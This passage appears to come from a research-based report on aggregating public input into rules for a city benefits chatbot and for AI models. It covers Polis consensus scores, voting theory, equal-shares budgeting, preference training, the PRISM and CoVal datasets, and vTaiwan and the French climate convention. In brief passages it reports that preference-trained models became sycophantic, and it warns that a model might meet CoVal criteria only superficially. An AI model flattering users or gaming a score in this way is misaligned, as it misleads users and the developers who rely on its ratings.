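| The chatbot should answer questions at night, when no staff are on duty | 90% | 40% | 75% | 0.36 |
| Every answer should include a caseworker's phone number | 72% | 72% | 72% | 0.52 |

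A simple count ranks night service first, but the score ranks the phone number first because most people in both groups want it. The multiplication is meant to have this effect. *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, explains that one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if every other group supports it.

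A group's size has almost no effect on its power over the score, which makes participant capture possible. If 50 of the 1,000 residents work for the chatbot's supplier and vote as a bloc, the clustering may put them in a group of their own. If they then all reject a statement that 90% of the other 950 support, the statement scores about 0.02, even though more than 85% of all participants agree with it.

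The same score can also describe different situations. Night service scores 0.36 with 90% support in one group and 40% in the other, as would a statement with 60% support in both. Night service has a strong objection to resolve in one group, while the other statement has lukewarm support in both. A convener should publish each group's share alongside the score.

The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups (0.9²) and 0.59 if there are five (0.9⁵). *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese consultation on Uber produced two groups and a later one on AI regulation produced five. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable. A fixed cut-off is also harder to meet when there are more groups. If the city promised to adopt every statement that scores at least 0.7, a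 statement would need about 84% support in each of two groups, or 93% in each of five. Taking the square root of the score for two groups, or the fifth root for five, puts both on the same scale.

That adjustment does not help if the software groups the residents differently. Suppose it had divided them by their views on privacy, and 75% of each group wanted night service while 72% of each wanted the phone number. Night service would score 0.56 and the phone number 0.52, reversing their order even though no one changed a vote. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score "can vary significantly" with the choice of groups.

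### What happened in 119 conversations

In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 6.5 million votes from 119 Polis consultations, which the program calls conversations. Half of them had more than 332 participants. The results show how much the software and the convener can contribute to a finding of public agreement.

The first problem is that the software has to sort participants into two to five groups. Of 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 had two, the minimum. A report of two groups is therefore weak evidence that the city is divided. The software would split residents into groups even if there were no real divisions among them, and "both groups agree" would then mean little more than "most people agree".

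Gelauff also recalculated the number of groups from the final votes and got the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. The recalculation gave more groups in 33 conversations and fewer in nine. Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, while the recalculation started afresh, and Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct. The number of groups matters because splitting a group in two usually lowers the score and almost never raises it. Before announcing that "all groups agree", the city should divide residents into two, three, four and five groups in turn and check whether the statement still has high support in every group each time.

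The order in which the software shows statements is another influence. For each new vote, it picks a statement at random, but gives some a much higher chance than others. The priority of a statement is

priority = [(1 − p) · (1 + E) · a · (1 + 8 · 2^(−S/5))]²,

where S is the number of votes so far, a is the estimated share who agree, p is the estimated share who pass, and E, the statement's extremity, measures how strongly it separates people on the map. The last factor gives new statements a boost that fades as votes come in. After ten votes, a statement that everyone accepted has a = 11/12, and one that everyone rejected has a = 1/12. The ratio is 11, and squaring it gives the accepted statement 121 times the priority if their extremity is equal. After 30 votes, the advantage is 961 times.

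Ten early voters can thus cause the software to almost stop showing a statement before the people who would support it arrive. Participants then spend most of their time on statements that are already popular. Showing an unpopular statement to fewer people doesn't in itself lower the share who agree with it, but it means that share is estimated from very few votes. The extremity factor partly offsets this by giving divisive statements more exposure.

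Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. A city that announces that more residents agreed than disagreed with a statement is therefore reporting a common result. The display order may contribute to this, but people may also prefer to submit statements they expect others to like.

From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement the same chance of appearing. A convener who ran a consultation in those months and reported that the software used its usual priorities would have been wrong. Results from before and during the bug are also hard to compare, because participants voted on a different mix of statements. Gelauff could find the error because the code is public. If an AI company ran a consultation on its own closed software, outsiders could not check the code for such errors.

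Conveners also shape the results. They wrote a median of 23 seed statements before anyone voted, and in 61% of conversations they added more later. A convener who reports agreement on a seed statement should disclose that they wrote it. Seed statements drew more disagreement than participants' statements, however, at 29% of votes compared with 17%. Moderation is harder to see from outside. Conveners rejected about 45% of all the statements that participants submitted, but a few very large conversations dominate that total, and the rate in most conversations was much lower. The software did not tell participants what had happened to their statements.

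Finally, most people vote on a small share of the statements. In open-ended conversations, where the convener let in many new statements, the median participant voted on about 15% of those available. 90% agreement on a statement therefore means 90% of the people who happened to see it, and they may differ from the rest. If two people each vote on a random 15% of 208 statements, the median number in these conversations, they will have only about five in common on average. The software has to place them on the same map mostly by filling in missing votes.

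In conversations with fewer statements, the median participant voted on 93% of them. Participants cast slightly more votes in the same time, just under four minutes. The city could therefore start with an open round and end with a fixed list of about 30 statements. Many residents would finish the list, so the city would have nearly complete votes on the statements it intends to cite.

Gelauff's findings about the code are firmer than those about people's behaviour, because anyone can read the formulas. Gelauff found the 119 conversations by searching for data that conveners had made public, so they are not a random sample, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them. The data seldom record when a convener accepted a statement or what each participant saw, so the 15% figure is an estimate. Because nobody assigned settings at random, the study cannot show that display order causes agreement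 or that shorter lists make people vote more. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment on display order by comparing conversations that ran under the two systems.

### Why high scores go to bland statements

Even with perfect clustering and complete votes, the score can favour statements that leave out the dispute, as the Habermas Machine's voting can. If 97% of both groups agree that "the chatbot should give accurate information", it scores 0.94. "The chatbot should send every doubtful case to a caseworker, even if everyone waits longer" might have 80% support in one group and 35% in the other, for a score of 0.28. The contractor needs an answer to the second statement, but if the city takes the 20 highest-scoring statements as residents' rules, it will probably leave that question out. Uptake may also be zero, because the city's draft probably already contains the bland statements.

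*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) similarly notes that a highly approved opinion may be one that everyone takes for granted and that is not central to the debate. Its mathematical model of consensus therefore includes salience, the importance of an issue to the discussion. Polis votes do not record importance, so a resident who barely cares and one whose benefits depend on the answer can cast the same "agree" vote. Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark statements as important to them.

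Whether people agree on a subject can depend on how the statements about it are worded. In the Uber consultation, the two groups disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated, but agreed that fair regulation was important. An official could not tell from that agreement alone whether to write another regulation. But both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance, a requirement specific enough to put into law.

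Real participants can agree on concrete proposals. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) looked at a 2018 Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, on how to improve the area. Residents voted 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it, and 606 to 25 that the city's utility should offer them internet service. Some of the other most popular statements were vaguer, such as the proposal that the city consider traffic when it looks at new developments.

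The problem gets worse when the software writes the statements as well as ranking them. In a 2023 experiment with the Bowling Green data, the Polis team asked Anthropic's model Claude to write new comments that were likely to get consensus. One ended with "Compromise and understanding can go a long way." Connor points out that the model's statements played down residents' complaints about developers and officials, and fears that such text would create "illusions of consensus". The Polis team could not test the statements on residents, so nobody knows how residents would have voted. A current model would write better sentences, but asking for whatever most people will accept would still favor statements that leave out the conflict.

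High-scoring statements can also conflict. Suppose that in each of two groups, 90% of residents want shorter waits and 90% want a caseworker to check every refusal. Both statements score 0.81, but the city may not have the staff to do both, and it could not tell from the votes which one residents would give up. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a Dutch civic association, told Connor that his group had stopped using Polis after one trial because it reported consensus among statements with no substantive connection.

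Critics objected to the Habermas Machine for treating consensus as a goal, and the same objection applies to Polis. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict no matter how carefully people listen. A rule on what the chatbot does in doubtful cases has to favor either speed or caution, so some residents will not get the rule they want.

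### What common ground is good for

The developers' best defence is that common ground gives people somewhere to start. Two groups that see each other as enemies may be surprised to find that both want drivers to have insurance, and can then spend their time on their remaining disagreements. Small and colleagues also argue that letting participants submit their own statements gives them power over the agenda, which a fixed questionnaire would leave with the sponsor.

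Ranking statements by popularity would be no better than using the group-aware score. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which 51% of participants support one set of statements and 49% support another. A list of the most popular statements would contain only the first set. The group-aware score at least keeps the 51% from presenting their demands as everyone's.

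The software's report also identifies the statements that best distinguish each group from the others, so no one has to discard the disputes. The city could accept the high-scoring statements as settled and rewrite each divisive one that bears on a real decision as a choice between workable rules. One such choice could be whether the chatbot should refer 20% of doubtful cases to a caseworker, with a two-day wait, or 60%, with a six-day wait. The panel of 60 could then discuss that choice after hearing what each option would cost.

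The city should decide beforehand whether it wants to measure opinion or bring people closer together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Introduction* says that Polis "both depicts and produces the public will", and plans to discuss the danger of engineering false consensus. These two aims conflict. The project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that participants may see results while they are still voting, which may influence their votes. To cite the percentages as a measure of opinion, the city should turn off the live map, and it still needs a representative sample. It can leave the map on to help residents find a compromise, but then it should not present the result as a poll.

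Some researchers would replace the clustering with methods from social choice theory, the mathematics of combining votes. These methods choose a list of statements that represents different groups in proportion to their size, rather than looking for statements that every group likes. An MIT master's thesis, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024), used a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample to compare Polis's summary with one from a social-choice method and one from a method that tries to keep the statements within each viewpoint consistent. Participants rated how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social-choice method consistently did better than Polis.

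This is good evidence that a list of statements can represent people better than Polis's current summary. However, it covers only how participants felt about the summaries. Venkat concludes that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before anyone can fully adapt it to real consultations. A more representative list may also contain more contradictions, because it includes statements from groups that disagree. The city would have a fairer picture of what residents want, but it could not put conflicting demands into the chatbot's instructions.

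## Choosing one set of rules for a divided public

After fairly listing residents' conflicting demands, the city must still choose one policy for its chatbot to follow in doubtful cases. It could hold a vote, but a vote can fail to produce a winner even when every voter has a clear opinion.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose the chatbot could refer doubtful cases to a caseworker, guess the answer and add a warning, or decline to answer and link to the official rules. Three residents rank these policies:

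| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refer | Guess | Decline |
| Ben | Guess | Decline | Refer |
| Carla | Decline | Refer | Guess |

Ana and Carla prefer referring over guessing, Ana and Ben prefer guessing over declining, and Ben and Carla prefer declining over referring. Whichever policy the city adopts, two of the three residents would rather switch to another.

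The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. It gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If residents vote first between referring and guessing, and then between the winner and declining, the city chooses declining. If they vote first between guessing and declining, and then between the winner and referring, it chooses referring.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method could do better. He looked for a way to turn people's rankings into a collective ranking that meets five conditions:

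1. It works no matter how people rank the options.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
4. It does not always follow the preferences of one particular person.
5. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no method meets all five when there are more than two options. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but many real disagreements are easier to settle. If the city has to choose between referring 20%, 40% or 60% of doubtful cases, and each resident prefers whichever figure is closer to their own ideal, a majority cycle cannot occur. Some people, following the political scientist William Riker, go too far when they conclude from the theorem that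 government by the will of the people is an illusion.

Arrow also assumed that people only rank the options. Letting people rate them instead can avoid the theorem's result, but someone then has to decide whether one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's. The theorem doesn't give officials a reason to decide without the public, since three officials could disagree in the same way as Ana, Ben and Carla.

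A language model can answer one request in countless ways, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people rank answers at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. But real opinions are not random, and a cycle among poor answers does no harm if a better answer beats them all.

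### Three ways to spend a million

Money is easier to divide between groups than a policy. Suppose a city has 1 million to spend on projects that cost 100,000 each. Of its 10,000 voters, 6,000 back the same ten projects and the other 4,000 all back a different ten. Most cities would fund the projects with the most votes until the money ran out, so the majority would get all ten of its projects and the minority none.

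The method of equal shares gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, on a website about the method, sets out the steps:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters, which gives each of them 100 in this example.
2. Drop any project whose supporters cannot afford it with their combined money.
3. Fund the project with the most votes, ignoring supporters who have spent all their money. A supporter who can pay only part of an equal share counts as a fraction of a vote.
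4. Divide the project's cost as equally as possible among its supporters.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the remaining voters' money cannot pay for anything they support.

Each majority project costs its 6,000 supporters 16.67 apiece, so they run out of money after six projects. Each minority project costs its supporters 25 apiece, so they can afford four.

| Rule | Majority's projects | Minority's projects | Unspent |
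|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Both groups must agree | 0 | 0 | 1 million |

Requiring agreement, as a high cut-off for group-aware consensus would, protects the minority from the majority but leaves both with nothing.

The shares do not always come out so evenly. If the groups had 5,500 and 4,500 voters, they could afford five projects and four, with 100,000 left over. Cities usually then repeat the calculation with a larger imaginary budget until the real one is nearly used up. When the imaginary budget reached about 109 per voter, the larger group could pay for a sixth project, and the result would again be six to four.

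### Equal shares in Wieliczka and Aarau

The Polish town of Wieliczka first used the method in April 2023, to spend 1 million złoty (about €220,000) on environmental projects. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that 6,586 people voted and 30 of the 64 projects won. It also reports that 18% of voters got none of the projects they had voted for under equal shares, while the usual count would have left 28% with none and the south of the municipality without a project. Half of the voters had chosen only one project, which made it hard for any method to satisfy them all.

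It can be hard to explain why a project lost. In Wieliczka, one 50,000-złoty project failed because its supporters had only 49,998 złoty left after helping to pay for other projects.

Aarau, a Swiss town of about 22,000 people, used equal shares two months later for a budget of 50,000 francs. Voters spread ten points over at least three of 33 projects. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 projects won, whereas the usual count would have funded seven. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, every district got something, while the usual count would have chosen only projects in the centre or for the whole city.

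The best-known losing project was "Wild bees' paradise", which was the third most popular, with support from about 34% of voters, but would have taken 40% of the budget. In surveys, the proportion of voters who preferred equal shares to the usual count rose from 54% before the vote to 80% after it. But only 41% thought it fair that the method made it hard for popular projects to win, and only 53% understood how it picked the winners. By the end of 2024, the town had carried out nine of the 17 projects and given more time to five others. The other three could not go ahead, mainly because of feasibility or cost.

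Most of this evidence comes from researchers who developed the method or helped run the votes. Their comparisons also assume that people would have proposed the same projects and voted the same way under the usual count, although Aarau had told residents that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) recalculated 35 budgets and found that equal shares did better on every measure of fairness but left voters slightly less satisfied in total. That loss seems reasonable if the same people would otherwise lose every year.

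### Why rules are harder to share than money

A town can build both a playground and a bee garden, but in any one conversation a chatbot must either guess or refuse to guess. If the city had it follow the majority's policy in a random 60% of doubtful cases and the minority's in the rest, claimants with identical problems would get different treatment for no reason they could accept.

Proportionality makes more sense across several rules. Suppose 1,000 residents must settle ten rules, and the same 600 disagree with the other 400 on every one. If they vote on each rule separately, the 600 always win. Suppose instead that each resident gets ten points to divide among the rules. Each member of the majority might put one point on every rule, while each member of the minority puts five on each of the two they care about most. The minority would then win those two rules by 2,000 points to 600 and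 lose the other eight. Benefit claimants could secure a rule on access to caseworkers this way and give up their preferred tone of voice.

The majority could block this by guessing which two rules the minority wants and putting its own points there. The winning rules might also clash, since nobody votes on whether they work together. Basic protections should stay out of the bargaining, so that claimants do not have to spend points to stop the chatbot from revealing their medical details.

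### How preference training counts votes

AI developers already combine conflicting opinions whenever they train a reward model on people's choices between answers, often without deciding how to treat the disagreement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the standard training formula orders answers in the same way as a Borda count, a voting rule named after a contemporary of Condorcet. An answer's Borda score is the average chance that a rater prefers it to each alternative:

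B(a) = average of P(a over b), taken over all other answers b.

Suppose the chatbot can guess, guess and also offer a caseworker, or only refer the user to a caseworker. Sixty per cent of raters rank the options in that order. The other 40 per cent rank the guess with the offer of a caseworker first, the referral second and the guess alone last.

| Answer | Preferred to the guess | Preferred to the combined answer | Preferred to the referral | Borda score |
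|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Guess and offer a caseworker | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refer | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The combined answer gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the guess to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise notes that such training can pass over an option that would beat every other one in a head-to-head vote. The combined answer may be a sensible compromise, because nobody ranks it last.

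But if the developer never shows raters the referral, the guess wins 60% to 40%. This breaks Arrow's fifth condition, because the order of two answers depends on whether raters see a third. A developer can therefore change what a model learns by choosing which answers raters compare, even if no rater changes their mind.

Raters can also manipulate the result. If the 60% pretend that the combined answer is the worst of the three, its score falls to 40% and the guess wins with 60%. An organised group that knows how the training works could do this.

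Comparisons also don't measure how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students. Suppose including this information lowers satisfaction by 1 point for each of 80 wealthy students and raises it by 20 points for each of 20 poorer students. Total satisfaction would rise by 320 points, but raters would reject the information by 80 to 20. The researchers prove that, in general, no number of such comparisons can show which answer has the higher average value.

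The theorem from Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often. Real training meets neither condition, so the Borda count only approximately describes what happens. The practical lesson is to keep a record of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, and used them to detect when a dataset mixed two conflicting standards, helpfulness and harmlessness. A wide range can show a developer that people disagree, but someone still has to choose the answer.

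Bachmann and colleagues propose extending this kind of analysis to deployed AI systems by treating a system as a voting rule and testing how it responds to people's preferences. If a company says its model reflects public opinion, outsiders could then ask which opinions would have to change for the model to behave differently.

### What people wanted in the PRISM data

PRISM, the dataset that Sana and colleagues used for their lottery experiment, also contains people's own descriptions of how AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed these short texts from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

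Even the people who asked for the truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus or cited sources, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted unpopular views that they thought companies were suppressing. A model that relied on expert consensus would satisfy some of them and annoy others.

Other requests conflicted. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned limits on content, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. Many people also made exceptions that a choice between two answers cannot express, such as allowing rude language only if a user asks for it.

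These percentages show what participants thought to mention, not how they would vote, and someone who did not mention honesty may have taken it for granted. Two people independently sorted a sample of the texts into categories and agreed only moderately. All the participants were English-speaking online workers, and *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a competing dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries. A broader sample might show even more disagreement.

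If people want different things, a separate model for each person might seem the answer. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this by inviting PRISM participants back two years later. In blind conversations, 530 people from 52 countries compared four versions of Llama:

- the standard model
- a model with instructions based on the participant's profile
- a model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together
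- a model trained to adapt to each participant's own ratings.

People preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but the personal version was only marginally better than the shared one. Both were also more sycophantic (they flattered users or agreed with them too readily) and more likely to build a relationship with the user. People preferred this behaviour in short conversations, though it may harm them over time. The experiment suggests that training on a varied group can achieve much of the benefit expected from personalisation. However, it used a small model and measured which conversations people enjoyed, so it does not show that one set of rules on contested moral questions would satisfy everyone.

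### How CoVal turns ratings into a score

In its 2025 collective alignment exercise, OpenAI recorded people's reasons as well as their choices. Participants from 19 countries each saw up to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. For each request, they ranked four answers, then rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants did not see. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dataset, which OpenAI released in January 2026.

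The full version of CoVal keeps about 15,000 usable criteria for 986 requests, including ones that conflict. Each criterion has the weight

weight = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total possible. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria only a little more weight. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 9 has a weight of 9 × 1 = 9, while one that 16 people rated 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. Sixteen moderately supportive people barely outweigh one enthusiast here, and they would tie if the enthusiast had chosen 10.

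The mean can also hide strong disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and another eight rate it −10, its weight is zero, the same as if none of them cared. Anyone who uses the score should therefore also look at the individual ratings.

The short version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request and gives them equal weight. Language models helped merge and select the criteria, and people reviewed the result. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

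In one of their examples, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short list requires the answer to have a neutral tone and no personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would support the second requirement, but it takes a side on a moral question and is hard to reconcile with the first. If a religious parent disagreed with it, nothing in the list would show that.

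To check whether the scores predict what people like, the researchers showed new answers to 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's overall order for 75% of pairs with the full version and 76% with the short one. Guessing would give 50% in each case.

CoVal therefore predicts a group's average opinion better than any one person's, as expected when people disagree. The test covered only 140 requests, and one of the three answers to each had been rewritten to meet participants' criteria. The test also cannot show that the short list is fair to minorities, because a score can match the average while going against the same people's views every time. Hitzig and colleagues recommend using CoVal mainly to diagnose and study models' behaviour, and warn that a model trained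 to maximise the score might learn to meet the criteria only superficially.

### Which method suits which question

The city should begin by separating rules that everyone needs from choices that each user can make. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that every AI system should be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, even where local preferences favour something else. Beyond those requirements, Kazeev and Phan would let systems vary in language, manners and legitimate trade-offs between values. They point out that people say they want honesty but tend to reward answers that agree with them.

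This is a good reason not to hold a vote on whether the chatbot may lie about someone's entitlement. However, the floor does not settle everything. PRISM participants disagreed about what counts as truthful. Some governments also require AI models to endorse particular claims, and Kazeev and Phan recognise that this may force a developer to obey or leave the country.

Offering several defaults works best when the choice affects only the person who makes it. One claimant could choose a warm tone and another a plain one, and neither would lose anything. Defaults can also vary by place, for instance if one city has enough caseworkers to take every doubtful case and another does not. Users should make the choice openly, because participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues preferred to state what they wanted rather than have a system infer it from their chat history or demographic profile.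 Separate defaults do not help when one person's choice harms another, or when all users share a limited service. If every claimant could demand an immediate caseworker, they would all wait longer.

When a question needs a single answer, a majority vote is reasonable if the options are workable and the losing side changes from one question to the next. If claimants lose every time, the city could give them points to distribute across a package of rules, or decide the questions that affect them most by a separate vote.

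Requiring consensus makes sense for new powers that would be dangerous to grant by mistake, such as letting the chatbot stop a payment. It is a poor way to choose between existing policies. If residents could not agree on what the chatbot should do in doubtful cases, it would keep following the contractor's original setting, which nobody voted for.

People will still disagree on some questions after hearing the arguments, and no voting method will produce an answer most of them accept as fair. The city should then publish how each group voted and each side's best argument, and name the official who will decide. That official might write: "The panel voted 32 to 28 for guessing. I chose referral because a wrong refusal can cost someone a month's rent." The 32 members may be angry, but they know who overruled them and why, and can take their case to the council. An AI company could do the same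 by naming the executive who approved a contested rule. The city should announce before the vote which questions it will decide this way, so that officials cannot claim a disagreement is irreconcilable just because they dislike the result.

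## From public input to written rules

After the city decides what its chatbot should do in doubtful cases, somebody has to write the decision down as a rule. The city's lawyers can undo months of work with a single phrase. Residents had asked for a caseworker before every refusal, but the lawyers changed this to "may refer users to a caseworker where appropriate", which lets the chatbot never offer one.

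Sponsors usually report how they used public input by describing a few changes they made. To measure how much of the input they adopted, an outsider needs the full list of recommendations, including the ones the sponsor would rather not discuss.

### How to measure uptake

The convener, or a critic with access to the documents, can build the list in five steps:

1. Copy every recommendation in the participants' own words, and split any that ask for two things.
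2. Next to each one, put the text of the relevant rule before the process began and the text afterwards, with dates.
3. Code the result as already in place, adopted, altered, deferred or rejected.
4. Record the sponsor's reason, who gave it and when.
5. Ask whether the change would have come anyway, and write down the evidence.

Two people should do the coding separately and publish the cases on which they disagree. Most disagreements will concern the "altered" code, because it covers both a corrected comma and a change that removes a rule's effect. Coders can judge how much an alteration matters by looking for situations that the recommendation and the final rule would treat differently. If the lawyers had changed "a caseworker" to "a caseworker or trained adviser", there would be few such situations. With "may refer where appropriate", every refusal is such a situation. A deferred recommendation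 needs a deadline, and coders should count the recommendation as rejected if the deadline passes without a decision.

The result can depend heavily on which codes are added together. Suppose residents make 40 recommendations. Four are already in place, and the city adopts six as written, alters 14, defers six and rejects ten. The mayor can add the first three groups and announce that the rules reflect 24 of the 40, or 60%. A critic can reply that the city adopted six, or 15%. The public needs the full list to see that both figures describe the same result. A simple count also gives a change of tone the same weight as a right of appeal, so the convener should ask participants to rank their recommendations by importance before the sponsor replies.

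The last step is the hardest. For each recommendation, let *after* be 1 if the final rules contain it and 0 if they don't. Let *before* be the same for the old rules, and *without* the same for the rules the sponsor would have had by then if it had never asked anyone. Averaged over all the recommendations,

adoption = after

change = after − before

influence = after − without.

Nobody can observe what the sponsor would have written without public input, but evidence can narrow it down. Influence is less likely if earlier drafts or minutes show that the sponsor had already planned the change, or if a new law required it. It is more likely if the sponsor had opposed the idea or was surprised by the result, as the Texas utilities were. Participants can also have influence when the text stays the same, by talking the sponsor out of a change it was about to make.

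A sponsor that wanted to know whether consultation changes its rules could collect better evidence in advance. Its staff could write down what they expect the rules to say in a year and leave the forecast with an outside body. The sponsor could also choose at random which rules go to consultation. A city with 40 rules due for review could put 20, chosen this way, to residents and review the other 20 as usual. If it then changed nine of the first set and four of the second, the best estimate would be that consultation caused about five changes. A difference that small could be chance, but a company with several hundred rules could get a firmer answer.

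The public can agree with the sponsor without having influenced the rules. Suppose 90% of residents agree that the chatbot must not reveal medical details. The law already required that rule before anyone asked them, so they had no influence on it. The city can still use the finding to identify rules that are unlikely to cause trouble. But any influence has to show up where residents disagreed with the city or stopped a change.

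### vTaiwan: from votes on Uber to a new kind of taxi

Advocates of consultation software often cite vTaiwan, which volunteers from the civic-tech community g0v started in 2014 at the invitation of a government minister. Roy and colleagues, who include Audrey Tang, an early vTaiwan contributor and later Taiwan's digital minister, describe a process in which people identify issues at weekly meetups and vote on statements in Polis. Smaller groups then hold moderated discussions to turn the statements with broad support into recommendations, which officials turn into policy. Roy and colleagues consider the conversations as important as the software, because the early ones produce good statements and the later ones produce workable proposals.

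The best-known case concerned UberX, a service that let people without a taxi licence carry passengers. Transport officials regarded it as illegal and had been fining Uber since 2014. The Polis vote opened in July 2015. In August, officials, Uber, taxi associations and academics went through the points of agreement, such as liability insurance, in a meeting that anyone could watch online. In 2016 the transport ministry created a category of taxi that passengers book through an app and that does not have to be yellow.

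The legislature raised the maximum fine, and Uber suspended its service in February 2017. It returned two months later using cars from licensed rental companies. In 2019 the ministry tightened the rules on rental cars, which pushed Uber's drivers towards the app-taxi category.

A coder would mark insurance as adopted, but officials already wanted drivers to have licences and insurance, so they might well have required it anyway. The new taxi category is better evidence of public influence, because it gave both sides part of what they wanted and went beyond the ministry's earlier policy of fining Uber. Fines and negotiations produced much of the rest of the outcome.

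vTaiwan's overall record rests on a figure from the project itself. Its website said that by August 2018 the process had handled 26 cases, and that 80% of them had led to "decisive government action". This would be about 21 cases. The figure counts cases in which the government did something, whether or not it did what participants had asked. Ministries also had to be willing to take part, so the cases were probably ones on which the government already wanted to act. A high rate of action is less impressive under those conditions.

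The reported number has since grown. In 2025 *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* credited vTaiwan with more than 200,000 participants and a contribution to 26 pieces of legislation. If these are the same 26 cases that people discussed, the paper counts discussed cases as laws.

Officials never had to follow the results, and vTaiwan depended on ministers who liked it. The minister who had invited the volunteers left office in 2016. Tang joined the government later that year and built up public participation inside it, including through Join, a state platform where ministries must reply to petitions with 5,000 signatures. After 2018 ministries largely stopped bringing cases to vTaiwan, though volunteers kept it going.

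In December 2024 vTaiwan and the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the country's internet addresses, held a roundtable on what Taiwan should consider when regulating AI. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, the organisers used Polis to find agreement and disagreement, tracked how opinions shifted during the workshops, and collected input for a planned Basic Law on AI. The government had already published a draft in July 2024. Crediting the roundtable with a clause in the final law therefore requires checking that the clause was missing from the draft and that no ministry, company or legislator had also asked for it.

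### France: 149 proposals and a promise of "no filter"

President Emmanuel Macron made a much stronger promise to the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, saying he would pass its proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He created the convention after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lottery, met from October 2019 to June 2020 to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 while respecting social justice.

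The members produced 149 proposals. In June 2020 Macron told them he accepted 146 and rejected three: a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, a 4% tax on large dividends, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He explained his reasons publicly, saying for instance that the dividend tax would discourage investment. More of their content was lost later, when ministries and parliament turned the accepted proposals into law.

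| Proposal | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|
| End domestic flights where a train takes under four hours | The law bans them where a train takes under two and a half hours | Altered |
| Tax new cars that weigh over 1,400 kg | The tax starts at 1,800 kg | Altered |
| Make ecocide, severe damage to the environment, a crime | The law uses the word for a lesser offence | Altered |
| Pause 5G until studies assess its effects | The government auctioned the frequencies in autumn 2020 | Rejected |
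| Limit motorway speed to 110 km/h | Macron refused in June 2020 | Rejected |

The flight ban shows why coders need to know when decisions were made. In spring 2020, before the convention voted on its final report, the government made its support for Air France conditional on dropping routes that a train could cover in under two and a half hours. The law used the same limit. The convention may have helped extend the rule to other airlines, but it did not set the limit. The ban covered only three routes in the end.

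Estimates of how many proposals the government adopted depend on what people count. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had taken up about 10% of the proposals intact. The government said it had acted on more than 100, including those it had adopted in part and those it had put into budgets and regulations as well as the climate bill. Reporterre's way of counting is closer to what "without filter" would have led members to expect. The government's count fairly shows whether the convention affected policy, but only if it excludes measures that were already under way. Members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account.

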